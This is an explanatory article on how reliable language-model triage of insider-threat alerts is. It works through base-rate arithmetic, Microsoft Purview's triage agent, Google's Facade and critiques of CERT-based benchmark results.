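# How reliable is AI triage in insider-threat detection? False escalations, alert fatigue and language models as security analysts

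## What insider-threat triage is and where language models enter it

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems will harm it, on purpose or through carelessness. An employee might steal a design or delete a database, or a contractor might send a confidential file to the wrong address. Many organisations monitor their staff for signs of this with software that raises an alert when activity matches a rule or departs from a learned pattern. Triage is the first decision on an alert, either to close it or to pass it on to a human investigator, which is called escalation.

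Vendors now sell language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to make that decision or prepare it. Unlike most security alerts, an insider alert concerns a particular colleague, so a wrong escalation starts an investigator going through an innocent person's files. If the model wrongly closes an alert, a thief keeps their access.

### Negligent, disgruntled, malicious

Security teams commonly sort insiders into three classes. Negligent insiders mean no harm but ignore the rules, for instance by storing client data on a portable drive, which they then lose. Disgruntled insiders want revenge, often over a missed promotion or a dismissal. Malicious insiders, in the narrow sense, want personal gain, such as money or an advantage in their next job.

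The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses slightly different categories. Its *Defining Insider Threats* separates intentional threats from unintentional ones, which include negligence and pure accidents such as a mistyped email address. It puts grievance and personal gain together under "malicious insider". The choice of scheme matters less for detection than one might expect, because all of these people can copy the same files at the same hour, and so can somebody who is doing their job.

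That is the main difference from an outside attack. An outsider has to get in first, by stealing a password, exploiting a flaw or planting malicious software, and a confirmed break-in has few innocent explanations. Insiders skip this step. The account is theirs, the password is correct, and the company itself granted the permissions. What separates theft from a day's work is intent, and an investigator can only infer intent from context: what the person's job requires, what their manager asked for, where the files went afterwards. (An outsider who logs in with a stolen password falls somewhere in between, since the logs then look like an employee's.)

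### One employee, from log to outcome

Joan, a hypothetical design engineer, has resigned, and her last working day is a Friday. At 11:40 p.m. on the Tuesday before, she downloads 1,400 files from her team's site on SharePoint, Microsoft's shared document store, and copies them to a USB drive.

The chain begins with logs. SharePoint records the account, the file names and the times, and monitoring software on Joan's laptop records the copy to the drive. In larger organisations, such records go to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs and lets analysts search them. The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches the SIEM and handles the alerts.

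Detectors then run over the logs. Some are rules with a fixed condition, such as more than 500 files copied to a removable drive within an hour. Others use behaviour analytics (often called UEBA, for user and entity behaviour analytics), software that learns what is normal for each user or device and scores departures from it. Joan usually opens about forty files a day, between nine and six, so both kinds of detector raise alerts. Microsoft's *Investigate Insider Risk Management activities*, the manual for a widely sold monitoring product, lists "Unusual activity for this user" as a risk factor in its own right. But people in the last week of a job routinely do unusual things, such as handing over projects, clearing out folders and looking for old payslips.

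Next the software combines all this into a risk score. According to an older edition of Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*, the company's product bases the score on the type, number and frequency of activities, the user's history of risky activity, and additional risks that make the activity more serious. The score determines whether the severity level is low, medium or high, and customers cannot change how scores map to levels. Joan's resignation can matter even before scoring, because a policy starts to score a user only after a "triggering event" brings that user into its scope.

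There are decent reasons to watch employees who are leaving. CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* describes new guidance on the period of raised risk around involuntary or contentious departures. Joan is leaving on good terms, but her last working date in the personnel system doesn't distinguish her from someone who is leaving angry.

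Once the score is high enough, the software raises an alert. Microsoft's product keeps one alert per user and adds new findings to it, so whoever triages the alert is judging a person's recent conduct more than any single event. If the analyst escalates the alert, an investigator opens a case, looks at the files, and perhaps talks to Joan's manager, the personnel department or a lawyer.

Two different explanations would produce the same logs until somebody asks a question. In one, Joan's manager asked her in person to copy the project archive to a drive for her successor, and she did it late because she was waiting for her children to fall asleep. In the other, she is taking the drive with her to a new job at a competitor.

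### Four outcomes and three measures

A triage decision on Joan can therefore turn out in four ways.

| | Joan is stealing the designs | Joan is handing over her work |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalate** | Right escalation | False escalation |
| **Close** | Wrongful closure | Right closure |

Three measures summarise how well a detector or triage model performs over many such decisions. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious items that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags.

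Precision, recall and false-positive rate are easy to confuse, so here is a hypothetical example. In one month, a team receives 200 alerts, 10 of which come from real insider cases. The model escalates 24 alerts, 8 of them real. Its precision is 8 out of 24, or 33%. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate is 16 out of the 190 innocent alerts, or about 8%. Two out of three escalated alerts therefore lead investigators to look into someone who has done nothing wrong, even though the false-positive rate is low.

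Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here because the base rate, the share of all items that are truly malicious, is so low. The model in the example gets 182 of 200 alerts right (91%), but a model that closed every alert unread would get 190 right (95%). The example's 5% base rate is a generous assumption, and a lower one would reduce precision further.

The 80% recall also overstates the system's performance, because it covers only the cases that raised an alert. Insiders whom the detectors missed are not among the 200.

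### Where a language model can sit

The earliest point where a language model can enter triage is the logs. Someone gives it a day or a week of an employee's activity as text and asks whether the activity looks malicious, so the model does the work of both the detector and the analyst. More commonly, the conventional detectors stay in place and the model sorts their alerts.

In a more ambitious design, the model investigates by querying the SIEM or a similar data store, reading the results and choosing the next query. DTEX (2026), an insider-risk software vendor, describes one such product, Triage Guardian, which pairs two models. An "Analyst" gathers evidence and forms a hypothesis, and a "Reviewer" checks the conclusion against set thresholds for confidence and quality. If the conclusion falls short, the system widens the time window and tries again, or passes the case to a human for review.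 The Reviewer can catch the Analyst's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones, and DTEX's announcement has no data on how often their mistakes overlap.

Language models also summarize alerts. In Microsoft's product, an analyst can press a Copilot button to get a short summary that lists the policy and activity behind the alert, the triggering event, the user's last working date if there is one, and the user's top risk factors. Nearly all of these items count against the user, and none is an innocent explanation. Although the model decides nothing here, an analyst who reads only the summary starts with a one-sided case against the user.

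Finally, a model can help trace the source of a leak by comparing the published text with internal documents and the records of who opened them. Press reports say OpenAI has used a model this way.

Unlike a score, all of these can interpret text. A risk score of 88 reflects how much Joan did and how unusual it was for her, but not why she did it. A language model can weigh file names, a ticket that reads "archive for successor", a job title and the notes from an earlier alert together. This context can lower or raise suspicion, and a folder of client lists, for example, would make the same download look worse.

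Triage can draw only on recorded activity. The detectors in Microsoft's product focus on the company's own services, and customers have to connect others, such as Dropbox or Salesforce, separately. As of 2024, Microsoft also shipped the product with every indicator switched off, so customers had to select the activities they wanted to detect. If Joan uploads the designs to a service that nobody connected, there may be no alert to triage.

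Permissions pose a similar problem because they are not always recorded. Her manager made the request in person, so a model that finds no record of permission cannot tell whether it was never given or just never recorded. More computing time does not resolve this, so someone has to ask the manager.

### Microsoft's triage agent, step by step

Insider Risk Management is the staff-monitoring part of Purview, Microsoft's suite for protecting and governing company data. Its Triage Agent runs on Security Copilot, Microsoft's language-model service for security teams. According to Microsoft's *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025), the agent moved from preview to worldwide release between late November and mid-December 2025. It works specifically on insider alerts, unlike many of the systems researchers have tested.

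An administrator turns on the agent and chooses the policies whose alerts it will sort. The agent then runs either on a single alert when an analyst requests it, or automatically on a schedule that Microsoft sets and customers cannot change. It can include alerts from up to 30 days before activation. The agent runs under the sign-in of whoever last saved its configuration. That sign-in expires after 90 days, and the agent then stops until somebody saves the configuration again.

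The agent ranks alerts by what Microsoft calls activity risk and user risk. Activity risk covers the actions most likely to move data out of the company, together with insights from past alerts. User risk covers attributes of the person, such as membership of a priority group defined by the customer or the number of cases currently open on them. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents*, a training unit, adds communication patterns, changes of role and employment status. Using open cases is somewhat questionable, because a case opened after a false escalation can push an employee's next alert up the queue before anyone has established that they did anything wrong.

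The agent does not analyse some material. During the preview, it read file content only from SharePoint and skipped alerts that consisted solely of email or device activity. In May 2026, months after the preview had ended, Microsoft's overview still listed this restriction and described it as a limit of the preview. If the restriction still applies, the agent can analyse Joan's alert because she took the files from SharePoint. It would have left the alert to a human if she had copied them to the USB drive from her laptop's own disk. The agent also handles only files of up to 2 megabytes, and many engineering drawings are larger.

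The agent sorts alerts into three groups, "Needs attention", "Less urgent" and "Not categorized" (for alerts it could not process), and attaches an explanation. Microsoft advises customers to analyse by hand any alerts the agent did not evaluate.

Formally, the agent does not close alerts. A human analyst confirms the alert and opens a case, adds it to an existing case, or dismisses it, and by default sees pseudonyms in place of employees' names. When Microsoft announced the agent, it cited an average of 66 data-security alerts per organisation per day, only some of them insider alerts, and said teams reviewed 63% of the total. That leaves about 24 alerts a day unreviewed. If a team starts with the alerts labelled "Needs attention" and runs out of time, those labelled "Less urgent" are in effect closed without a human decision. Analysts can also dismiss alerts in bulk, up to 400 at a time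 according to the older edition of the manual.

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of whether the agent learns from analysts' feedback. In the launch announcement, it promised that analysts could correct the agent in plain language, for example by explaining that an action is regular business for a certain group, and that the agent would adapt within hours. According to the 2025 release notice, analysts can report a wrongly sorted alert, but the report goes to Microsoft and "is not used for agent memory". In the same notice, Microsoft said it was switching off custom instructions, the plain-language rules by which a customer tells the agent what to prioritise, and promised to restore them in 2026.

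Yet Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure IRM Alert Triage Agent*, which was online in April 2026, says the agent applies an analyst's corrections to later alerts for the same user and policy. The training unit also says custom instructions work for insider alerts, while the May 2026 overview limits them to a related agent that handles data-loss alerts.

The release notice is probably the more reliable guide because it announces a specific change on a specific date, and the later overview agrees with it about custom instructions. A customer can check the rest by correcting a few alerts and seeing how the agent sorts similar ones afterward. The check is worthwhile because, if the agent does not retain corrections, it may put an employee whose job involves large uploads at night in "Needs attention" month after month, however often an analyst clears them.

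### What changed in 2026

Microsoft announced a new version of the agent on its security blog, with a "reasoning layer" for multi-step analysis of the logs (MSlotwinski, 2026, *Introducing a faster, more intelligent, end-to-end insider risk investigation experience*). The agent would also show the employee's role, last working date and earlier alerts at the top. Administrators have to turn the new version on themselves, according to Microsoft's *Enhancements to the Data Security Triage Agent* (2026). By 28 July, Microsoft's *Data Security Triage Agent in IRM Enhancements* (2026) listed it as launched.

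Two other features in the same announcement have opposite effects for someone like Joan. Analysts can preview a file's content before they open a case, which gives them a chance to notice that the "exfiltrated" documents are harmless. They can also open a case without waiting for the system to collect the files, and an organisation can have up to 2,000 active cases. This makes correct escalations faster, but it also makes false ones easier.

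The change most relevant to triage is to the layout. Until 2026, the agent's verdicts appeared on a separate dashboard from the standard list of alerts. Microsoft's *Unified alert queue* merges the two, making the agent's category a column in the list every analyst works from. Worldwide rollout is planned for October.

The merger also retires Alert Spotlight, an older feature that used a fixed rule to highlight alerts with a risk score of at least 85 that also met at least three of four listed conditions. An analyst could check by hand why an alert was highlighted. The agent supplies a written rationale, which may well be more informative, but nobody can recompute it. According to another notice, from Microsoft (2026), the agent's summaries also appear in Defender, the company's general security console, with full release scheduled for December.

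Microsoft's overview, set-up guide, training unit and release notices describe the agent's features in detail, but they do not report precision, recall, a false-positive rate or any other error rate for the 2025 version or its successor. Microsoft may have such figures internally, since it collects customers' reports of wrongly sorted alerts.

DTEX does cite an accuracy figure for its rival product, "100%", which one unnamed Australian government agency reported. The figure is hard to interpret because DTEX doesn't state in its announcement how many alerts the figure covers, how many of them were real cases, or whether anyone rechecked the alerts the system had judged harmless.

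Customers can measure some of this themselves. Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, recommends that security chiefs use Purview's alert classification to report to their boards on the quality of insider-risk detection. Customers can estimate precision from the labels on alerts their analysts have opened. Recall is harder to estimate because analysts would also have to open a sample of the "Less urgent" alerts, and organisations buy the agent largely to avoid spending time on those.

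## Why most flagged employees are innocent

Even a detector that is rarely wrong about any one person will mostly flag innocent people, because almost everyone it screens is innocent. The team in the earlier example had 10 real cases among 200 alerts. Real cases are far rarer when an organisation screens its whole staff, so precision, the share of flagged people who are real cases, is lower too.

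### Bayes' rule for an alert

Suppose an organisation screens N employees, and a share b of them are insiders. A detector with recall r and false-positive rate f then flags N × b × r insiders and N × (1 − b) × f innocent employees. In the formula for precision, N cancels out:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Bayes' rule converts the probability that the detector flags an insider, which a vendor can test, into the probability that a flagged person is an insider, which the investigator needs to know.

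In a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, 10 of them insider threats, a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 9 of the threats and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent employees. Only 9 of the 109 flagged employees would be threats, a precision of about 8%.

A flag is still strong evidence. The odds that an employee is an insider are 1 to 999 before a flag. The flag multiplies them by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which brings them to about 1 to 11. The flagged employee is still probably innocent because insiders are so rare. Catching all 10 insiders would raise precision only from about 8% to 9%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15%.

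Suppose a second stage, such as a language model, reviews the 109 flagged employees and removes 90% of the false flags but also 35% of the true ones. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports rates close to these for language models on simulated security alerts.

| | Insiders | Innocent employees | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole staff | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
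| After the detector | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| After the second stage | about 6 | about 10 | 37% |

The second stage spares 90 innocent people an investigation and cuts the workload from 109 cases to 16. It also closes the alerts on three insiders. The detector had already missed one, so four of the ten insiders now go undetected. Of the 16 people still under suspicion, 10 are innocent.

Whether the second stage helps depends partly on how many cases the team can investigate. If the team has time for all 109, using the second stage means it would miss three insiders it would otherwise have found. If it has time for only 16, it would find one insider on average by picking cases at random and about six by using the second stage.

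### Intrusions and spies

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. The paper's introductory example is a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

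Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in 10 records each, so 1 record in 50,000 is malicious. Even if a detector caught every malicious record, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for 66% of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, if it caught a more realistic 70% of malicious records, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every malicious record. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his target of 1 in 100,000.

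His scenario mostly concerns direct attacks, often over a network, and assumes two a day. Few employers have that many insider cases, so the requirement for insider detection is even stricter.

Axelsson also calculated the probability that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. It is always close to 1, even for a poor detector, because real incidents are so rare. The share of a triage model's closures that are correct is therefore a poor measure of the model, though vendors and customers may be tempted to use it. In the 10,000-employee company, the second stage closes about 93 alerts, and about 97% of those closures are correct, yet they include a third of the insiders flagged by the first stage.

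A US National Research Council committee worked through the same problem for spies in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector screening at government sites such as the Department of Energy's laboratories. The review concerns insiders, though the polygraph measures heart rate and similar signals instead of computer activity. The committee assumed 10,000 examinees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone could expect of real polygraph screening. The index is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen spy gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen loyal employee.

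An agency that set the threshold to catch 80% of the spies would catch 8 of the 10, but it would also flag 1,598 loyal employees. A much stricter threshold would flag only 39 loyal employees but miss 8 of the 10 spies. It would classify more than 99.5% of examinees correctly, yet only 2 of the 41 people flagged, about 5%, would be spies.

The committee concluded that if agencies use the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as a basis for action against the employee. Doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. Insider alerts are sometimes easier to check, since an investigator can ask Joan's manager whether she was told to copy the archive.

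### A measured case: 385 log lines

Two language models showed the same pattern in an experiment by Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 generated artificial log lines, each recording details such as a user, a command, a program and a network address. One file held 385 lines, four of them malicious, including one in which a user tried to open a command shell through an unapproved program. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o each read the file three times, in batches of 32 lines, and labelled every line. They also read a control file of 385 innocent lines once.

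| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious lines found in each run | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Innocent lines flagged, by run | 39, 35 and 42 of 381 | 169, 165 and 174 of 381 |
| Average false-positive rate | 10% | 44% |
| Average precision | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Average AUC | 0.994 | 0.960 |
| Innocent lines flagged in the control file | 45 of 385 | 177 of 385 |

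A program that called every line innocent would have had an accuracy of 0.99, better than either model.

The AUC figures can be this high while precision is low because AUC measures only how well a model ranks malicious lines above innocent ones. A value of 0.994 means that, on average, only about 2 of the 381 innocent lines rank above a given malicious one. Precision also depends on the threshold for calling a line suspicious, and Sonnet 3.7 set it low enough to flag about 39 innocent lines. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either, so it would stay the same if malicious lines were a thousand times rarer.

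Another reason to distrust these AUC values is the formula that Gelman and colleagues give for scoring each line. Normally, a line's score is the model's stated confidence if the model flagged the line, and one minus that confidence if it cleared the line. Their formula uses the true label in place of the model's verdict. An innocent line that the model flagged with 90% confidence would then score 0.1, as though the model had cleared it, and the mistake would improve the AUC. The formula may be a misprint, but they also state that they left the confidence scores out of the statistical analysis, so it is unclear how they calculated AUC. The counts of right and wrong flags don't depend on the AUC calculation.

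The file's base rate of about 1 malicious line in 100 is also unrealistically high. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, Bayes' rule gives a precision of about 1% for Sonnet 3.7 and 0.2% for GPT-4o, or roughly 100 and 450 flags for each correct one. The control file is probably closest to an ordinary day at most companies, because its logs contain no insider activity and every flag is therefore false.

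The perfect recall deserves less weight than the false alarms because it rests on only four malicious lines, which all three runs reused. A model that catches 80% of malicious lines would find all four about 41% of the time. These four may also have been easy to identify, because the logs include a field recording whether the program is approved. In the two lines that Gelman and colleagues print, the innocent one has an approved program and the malicious one does not. Both models are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current products. The models also judged single lines without the sequence of events around them, which investigators and most triage products would rarely do.

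### Per event, per person, per year

A false-positive rate of 1% is hard to interpret without knowing what is being counted. In the 10,000-employee company, it was 1% of people in a single screening. Gelman and colleagues measured the false-positive rate per log line, and an employee can generate many lines in a morning. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and left it open, treating every ten audit records as one event.

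If a detector judges an innocent employee n times, with an independent chance f of a false flag each time, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If f is 10% per line, that chance reaches 88% after 20 lines. Even at 0.1% per day, an employee has a 22% chance of a false flag over 250 working days. In a company of 10,000, that means about ten false flags a day and about 2,200 innocent people flagged at least once in the year.

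In practice the errors are not independent. Someone who always works at night may look odd every night, so the flags fall repeatedly on fewer people. Google has run Facade, an insider-threat detector, on its own staff since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) report in *Facade* that the same people tended to rank high from one day to the next, so they excluded from their test anyone analysts had audited in the preceding seven days.

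Facade checks each access to a document, database table or internal website against what would be expected from the employee's role and colleagues. It is not a language model. For the test, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks simulating attacks by trying to reach sensitive information outside their normal work, amid real background activity.

The highest-ranked attack event was within the top 3 in a million. But analysts would have had to audit 1 event in 10,000 to detect attacks on most of the four kinds of target. At Google's volume of about 10 billion events a year, that is thousands of events a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues judged too many to audit. They got better results by ranking people instead, combining each person's unusual actions over seven days into one score. With ten audits a day, Facade found 3 or 4 of the 15 attackers, assuming for simplicity that analysts recognise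 every attacker they audit.

That is a recall of 20 to 27%, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 employees investigated on any given day. Ten audits a day still add up to 3,650 a year, nearly all of them presumably of innocent people.

### When the second stage repeats the first one's mistakes

For the 10,000-employee company, multiplying the rates of the two stages gave a recall of 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.59, and a false-positive rate of 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. According to the National Research Council, the rates can be multiplied this way only if the tests are independent, and any dependence limits the gain. For innocent employees, independence means that the model is no more likely to make a mistake when the detector has made one.

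A language model's false-positive rate is often higher on the people a detector flags than on ordinary employees. Suppose the model's developers measured a 10% rate on ordinary employees. The detector sends the model the 100 innocent people whose behaviour looks most like theft, and because the model reads the same logs, it might well flag half of them. Fifty innocent people then remain under suspicion instead of ten, and precision is about 10% instead of 37%.

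Shared evidence can also reduce the loss of recall. The insiders a detector catches are probably the more blatant ones, which the model may also catch easily. If the model always agreed with the detector, it would keep every insider the detector flagged but clear no innocent employees, so the company would gain nothing by paying for a second stage.

The second stage needs evidence that the first did not have. Joan's midnight download set off the detector, and a model given only the record of that download has no better basis for clearing her than the detector had. A ticket about the handover would provide that basis.

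In one case from *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), which tests models on a simulated company, most models misused the extra evidence they were given. An insider called Jax tricked a colleague, Chris, over the phone and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models escalated Chris because of the strange login. At the next stage, each model received Chris's full record, and eight still rated him suspicious or a likely threat, largely because of the same login. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, detected that the login came from an unfamiliar device while Chris was working normally on his own device, and cleared him.

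Using a different model for the second stage may help less than hoped, because different models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered incorrectly. In one dataset, two models would choose the same wrong answer about 13% of the time by chance, and every pair agreed more often than that. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

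Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often. Neither result comes from security work, so how much the errors of two triage models overlap is unknown. A company that pairs models, as DTEX does, would have to measure this on innocent employees whom a detector has already flagged.

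### Alert budgets and the effect of scale

A security team cannot control its base rate, but it can decide how many alerts to read. Its alert budget, the number of false alarms it can handle in a day, depends on how long each one takes to check and how tired the analysts get. Recall within that budget is more useful than recall alone because it counts only the attacks that analysts would have had time to find.

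For years, researchers have judged insider-threat detectors by how many malicious users they catch when analysts can investigate only a fixed number of people each day. *ADSAGE* (2020) assumes that a team investigates the k most suspicious users each day, and defines recall as the share of that day's malicious users who are among those k. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) reports that its best system reached 90% recall only if analysts investigated 250 users a day. That cut the analysts' reading by 93.5%, but few teams can investigate 250 people a day.

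Canale's version of the measure counts only false alarms against the budget. It is the share of attacks found by working down from the highest-scored alert until false alarms exceed a limit, such as ten a day. Canale compared detection methods in a simulation of a large technology company, before any language model processed the alerts.

| Detection method | Recall at its normal setting | False alarms a day | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
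|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 0.73 | 4,640 | 0 |
| Behaviour baselines | 0.56 | 317 | 0.07 |
| Tuned correlation rules | 0.60 | 62 | 0.52 |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 0.62 | 30 | 0.49 |
| Tuned graph fusion | 0.71 | 19 | 0.71 |

Signatures, which match single events against known bad patterns, have the highest recall in the table but are useless to a team that can handle only ten false alarms a day. Even at 100 false alarms a day, they detect only 1% of the attacks.

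Rarity-weighted fusion does better by combining weak signals about the same person or device and discounting rules that fire often. A signal with score s, from a rule that fires f times a day, gets the weight s / (1 + f/10). A signal with a score of 0.8 weighs 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but 0.08 if it fires 90 times. Each new weight w raises the current risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), so two signals with weights of 0.5 give a risk of 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. This formula treats the signals as independent, so two rules that react to the same midnight download can count as two pieces of evidence. Graph fusion also passes some of the risk to linked people, devices and services, which helps most when an attack crosses several systems.

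Canale also tested the methods on insider cases in CERT r4.2, a widely used dataset from a simulated company. Behaviour baselines found 89% of the cases but raised 291 false alarms a day, while fusion found about 46% and raised between 1.5 and 5.4.

A budget of ten false alarms a day becomes harder to meet as the organisation grows. When Canale multiplied people and traffic by ten, false alarms from signatures rose from about 4,600 to 65,000 a day. A stronger pipeline sends severe alerts straight to analysts and fuses the rest, but its recall within the budget fell from 0.62 to 0.32, because there was ten times as much innocent activity and the limit was still ten false alarms. Ten a day is one for every 20 people in the original simulation of 200, but one for every 10,000 in a company with 100,000 employees.

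Canale's figures are probably optimistic for other reasons too. Every system in the simulation keeps complete logs, and Canale used the true labels to choose the best threshold for each method. When Canale fixed the thresholds in advance, the tuned fusion methods kept nearly all their recall but produced more than ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven test simulations. The 26 attack types include stolen accounts and compromised software as well as insiders.

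The simulation's least realistic feature is its base rate of about 35 attacks a day among 200 people. At that rate, rarity-weighted fusion finds about 17 attacks a day with ten false alarms. In a company with one real case a month and the same recall, a team that used its full budget of ten false alarms a day would review about 600 of them for each insider it found.

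## How language models do on simulated insider cases

Canale's 200-person company is simulated, as is nearly every other company in which researchers have tested language models on insider threats. The published scores are often excellent, and several systems catch more than 95% of the malicious activity. But the scores are a poor guide to false escalations, because most of the tests contain far too little innocent activity, and one contains no innocent employees. A smaller test from March 2026 is more useful here because it measured how many innocent employees each model flagged.

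### Why the companies are invented

To publish a real test set, a company would have to release its employees' emails, browsing and file access, including those of people it had investigated. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) say that privacy and legal limits are why such data rarely become public. Labelling the data is also a lot of work, because a large company can produce millions of log entries a day and somebody has to decide which of them belong to an insider. The labels would cover only the insiders the company had caught, so if a detector flagged an undiscovered thief, it would be scored as a false alarm.

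Two public datasets come closer to reality. Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) released real login and network records, but no emails or documents. TWOS contains data from 24 participants in a competition that rewarded both normal and malicious behaviour. Its messages come from real people, but the participants were active around the clock, which is unusual for an office.

The standard test data is the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, a simulation from Carnegie Mellon University. The employees and their routine activity are synthetic, and experts added the malicious activity by hand. *INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) nevertheless calls two of the dataset's releases "real-world" in its abstract. Both releases cover January 2010 to June 2011.

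| | CERT r4.2 | CERT r5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Insiders among them | 70 | 99 |
| Recorded activities | 32,770,222 | 79,856,664 |
| Malicious activities | 7,316 | 10,306 |
| Malicious share of activities | about 1 in 4,500 | about 1 in 7,700 |

In the r4.2 dataset, 7% of employees are insiders, compared with 0.1% in the hypothetical company used earlier. Malicious activities make up a much smaller share of all activities, so the full logs would be a hard test.

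The insiders in r4.2 follow three scripts. In one, an employee starts logging in after hours, uses a removable drive, uploads data to wikileaks.org and resigns. In another, an employee looks for work at competitors and copies more and more data to a thumb drive before leaving. In the third, a disgruntled administrator installs a keylogger on a supervisor's machine, then uses the stolen password to cause a panic. A detector that learned these three scripts could find all 70 insiders without learning much about insiders in general. A later release, r6.2, has only five insiders, each with a different script.

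CERT records logons, emails, file access, websites and removable devices. Yu and colleagues point out that it has no network traffic or system calls. Flynt adds that it lacks records from login services, chat messages, work tickets and any case of one colleague deceiving another. A ticket reading "archive for successor" could clear Joan, but CERT doesn't include tickets in the data it provides to a model.

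The emails in CERT have little meaning either. The sample that Yu and colleagues print consists of sentences about the ballet *Sylvia*. They asked five security experts to rate 100 log entries from each of several datasets for realism, on a scale from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78 and TWOS 4.25. (The daily rhythm of activity in CERT did look normal.)

### What the scores on CERT measure

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, describe a system in use at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu. Several language models judge each log entry and then vote, each with a weight based on its earlier performance:

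weight = 100 × (α × precision + β × recall + γ × accuracy + δ × (1 − false-positive rate))

The four coefficients add up to 1, and the company can raise one of them if, for example, false alarms matter most. Only models with a weight above 80 can vote. The system labels an entry malicious if the models that voted for that label hold more than half of the total weight.

With equal coefficients, the published scores on r4.2 give DeepSeek-V3 a weight of 97 and DeepSeek-R1 a weight of 84. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, also gets 84. The other three models fall below 80, which leaves three voters. Any two of these outweigh the third, so the weighted vote works as a simple majority, and R1 and its distilled model can together outvote DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate model.

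The results show no gain from voting. All four of RedChronos's scores are identical to those of DeepSeek-V3 alone on r4.2, and to those of the distilled Qwen model on r5.2. Li and colleagues also based the voting weights on the models' test-set scores and tuned their prompts on 4,000 log entries from r4.2, one of the two releases they report scores for.

INSIGHT-LLM uses a single language model, Llama 3 8B. Separate programs first turn an employee's activity into four numerical summaries, which cover the text, its mood, the order of events and the links between people and resources. Song and Zheng fine-tuned the model (trained it further on labelled examples) to combine these summaries into a verdict. They trained on activity from 2010 and tested on the first half of 2011.

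Both systems have high precision, but precision depends on the share of malicious items in the test. Bayes' rule can be turned round to recover that share, b, from the published precision p, recall r and false-positive rate f:

b / (1 − b) = (p × f) / ((1 − p) × r)

The last column of the table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to the full dataset.

| | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Implied malicious share of the test | Precision at the dataset's own share |
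|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedChronos, r4.2 | 0.933 | 0.987 | 2.2% | 24% | 1.0% |
| RedChronos, r5.2 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 1.9% | 43% | 0.7% |
| INSIGHT-LLM, r4.2 | 0.963 | 0.968 | 4.8% | 56% | 0.5% |
| INSIGHT-LLM, r5.2 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 5.0% | 51% | 0.2% |

Li and colleagues tested RedChronos on fewer than 20,000 of the innocent entries in r4.2 so that they could compare their results with earlier work. If the 2.2% false-positive rate held for all of r4.2, the system would raise about 1,300 false flags a day in a company of 1,000 people.

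Song and Zheng do not report cutting the innocent activity, but their precision and false-positive rate fit together only if about half of the tested activities were malicious. Another of their figures is plainly wrong. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single number called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 always lies between precision and recall. Song and Zheng report an F1 of 0.971 on r4.2, which is higher than both the precision and the recall they report, so their other scores deserve some caution as well.

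Removing the text summaries lowered precision on r4.2 from 0.96 to 0.68 and raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 36%, the largest loss from removing any part of the system. This is odd because most of the dataset's text is meaningless. The summaries may help because the scripts for the simulated cases leave telltale words such as "wikileaks.org", which a real thief would be unlikely to provide.

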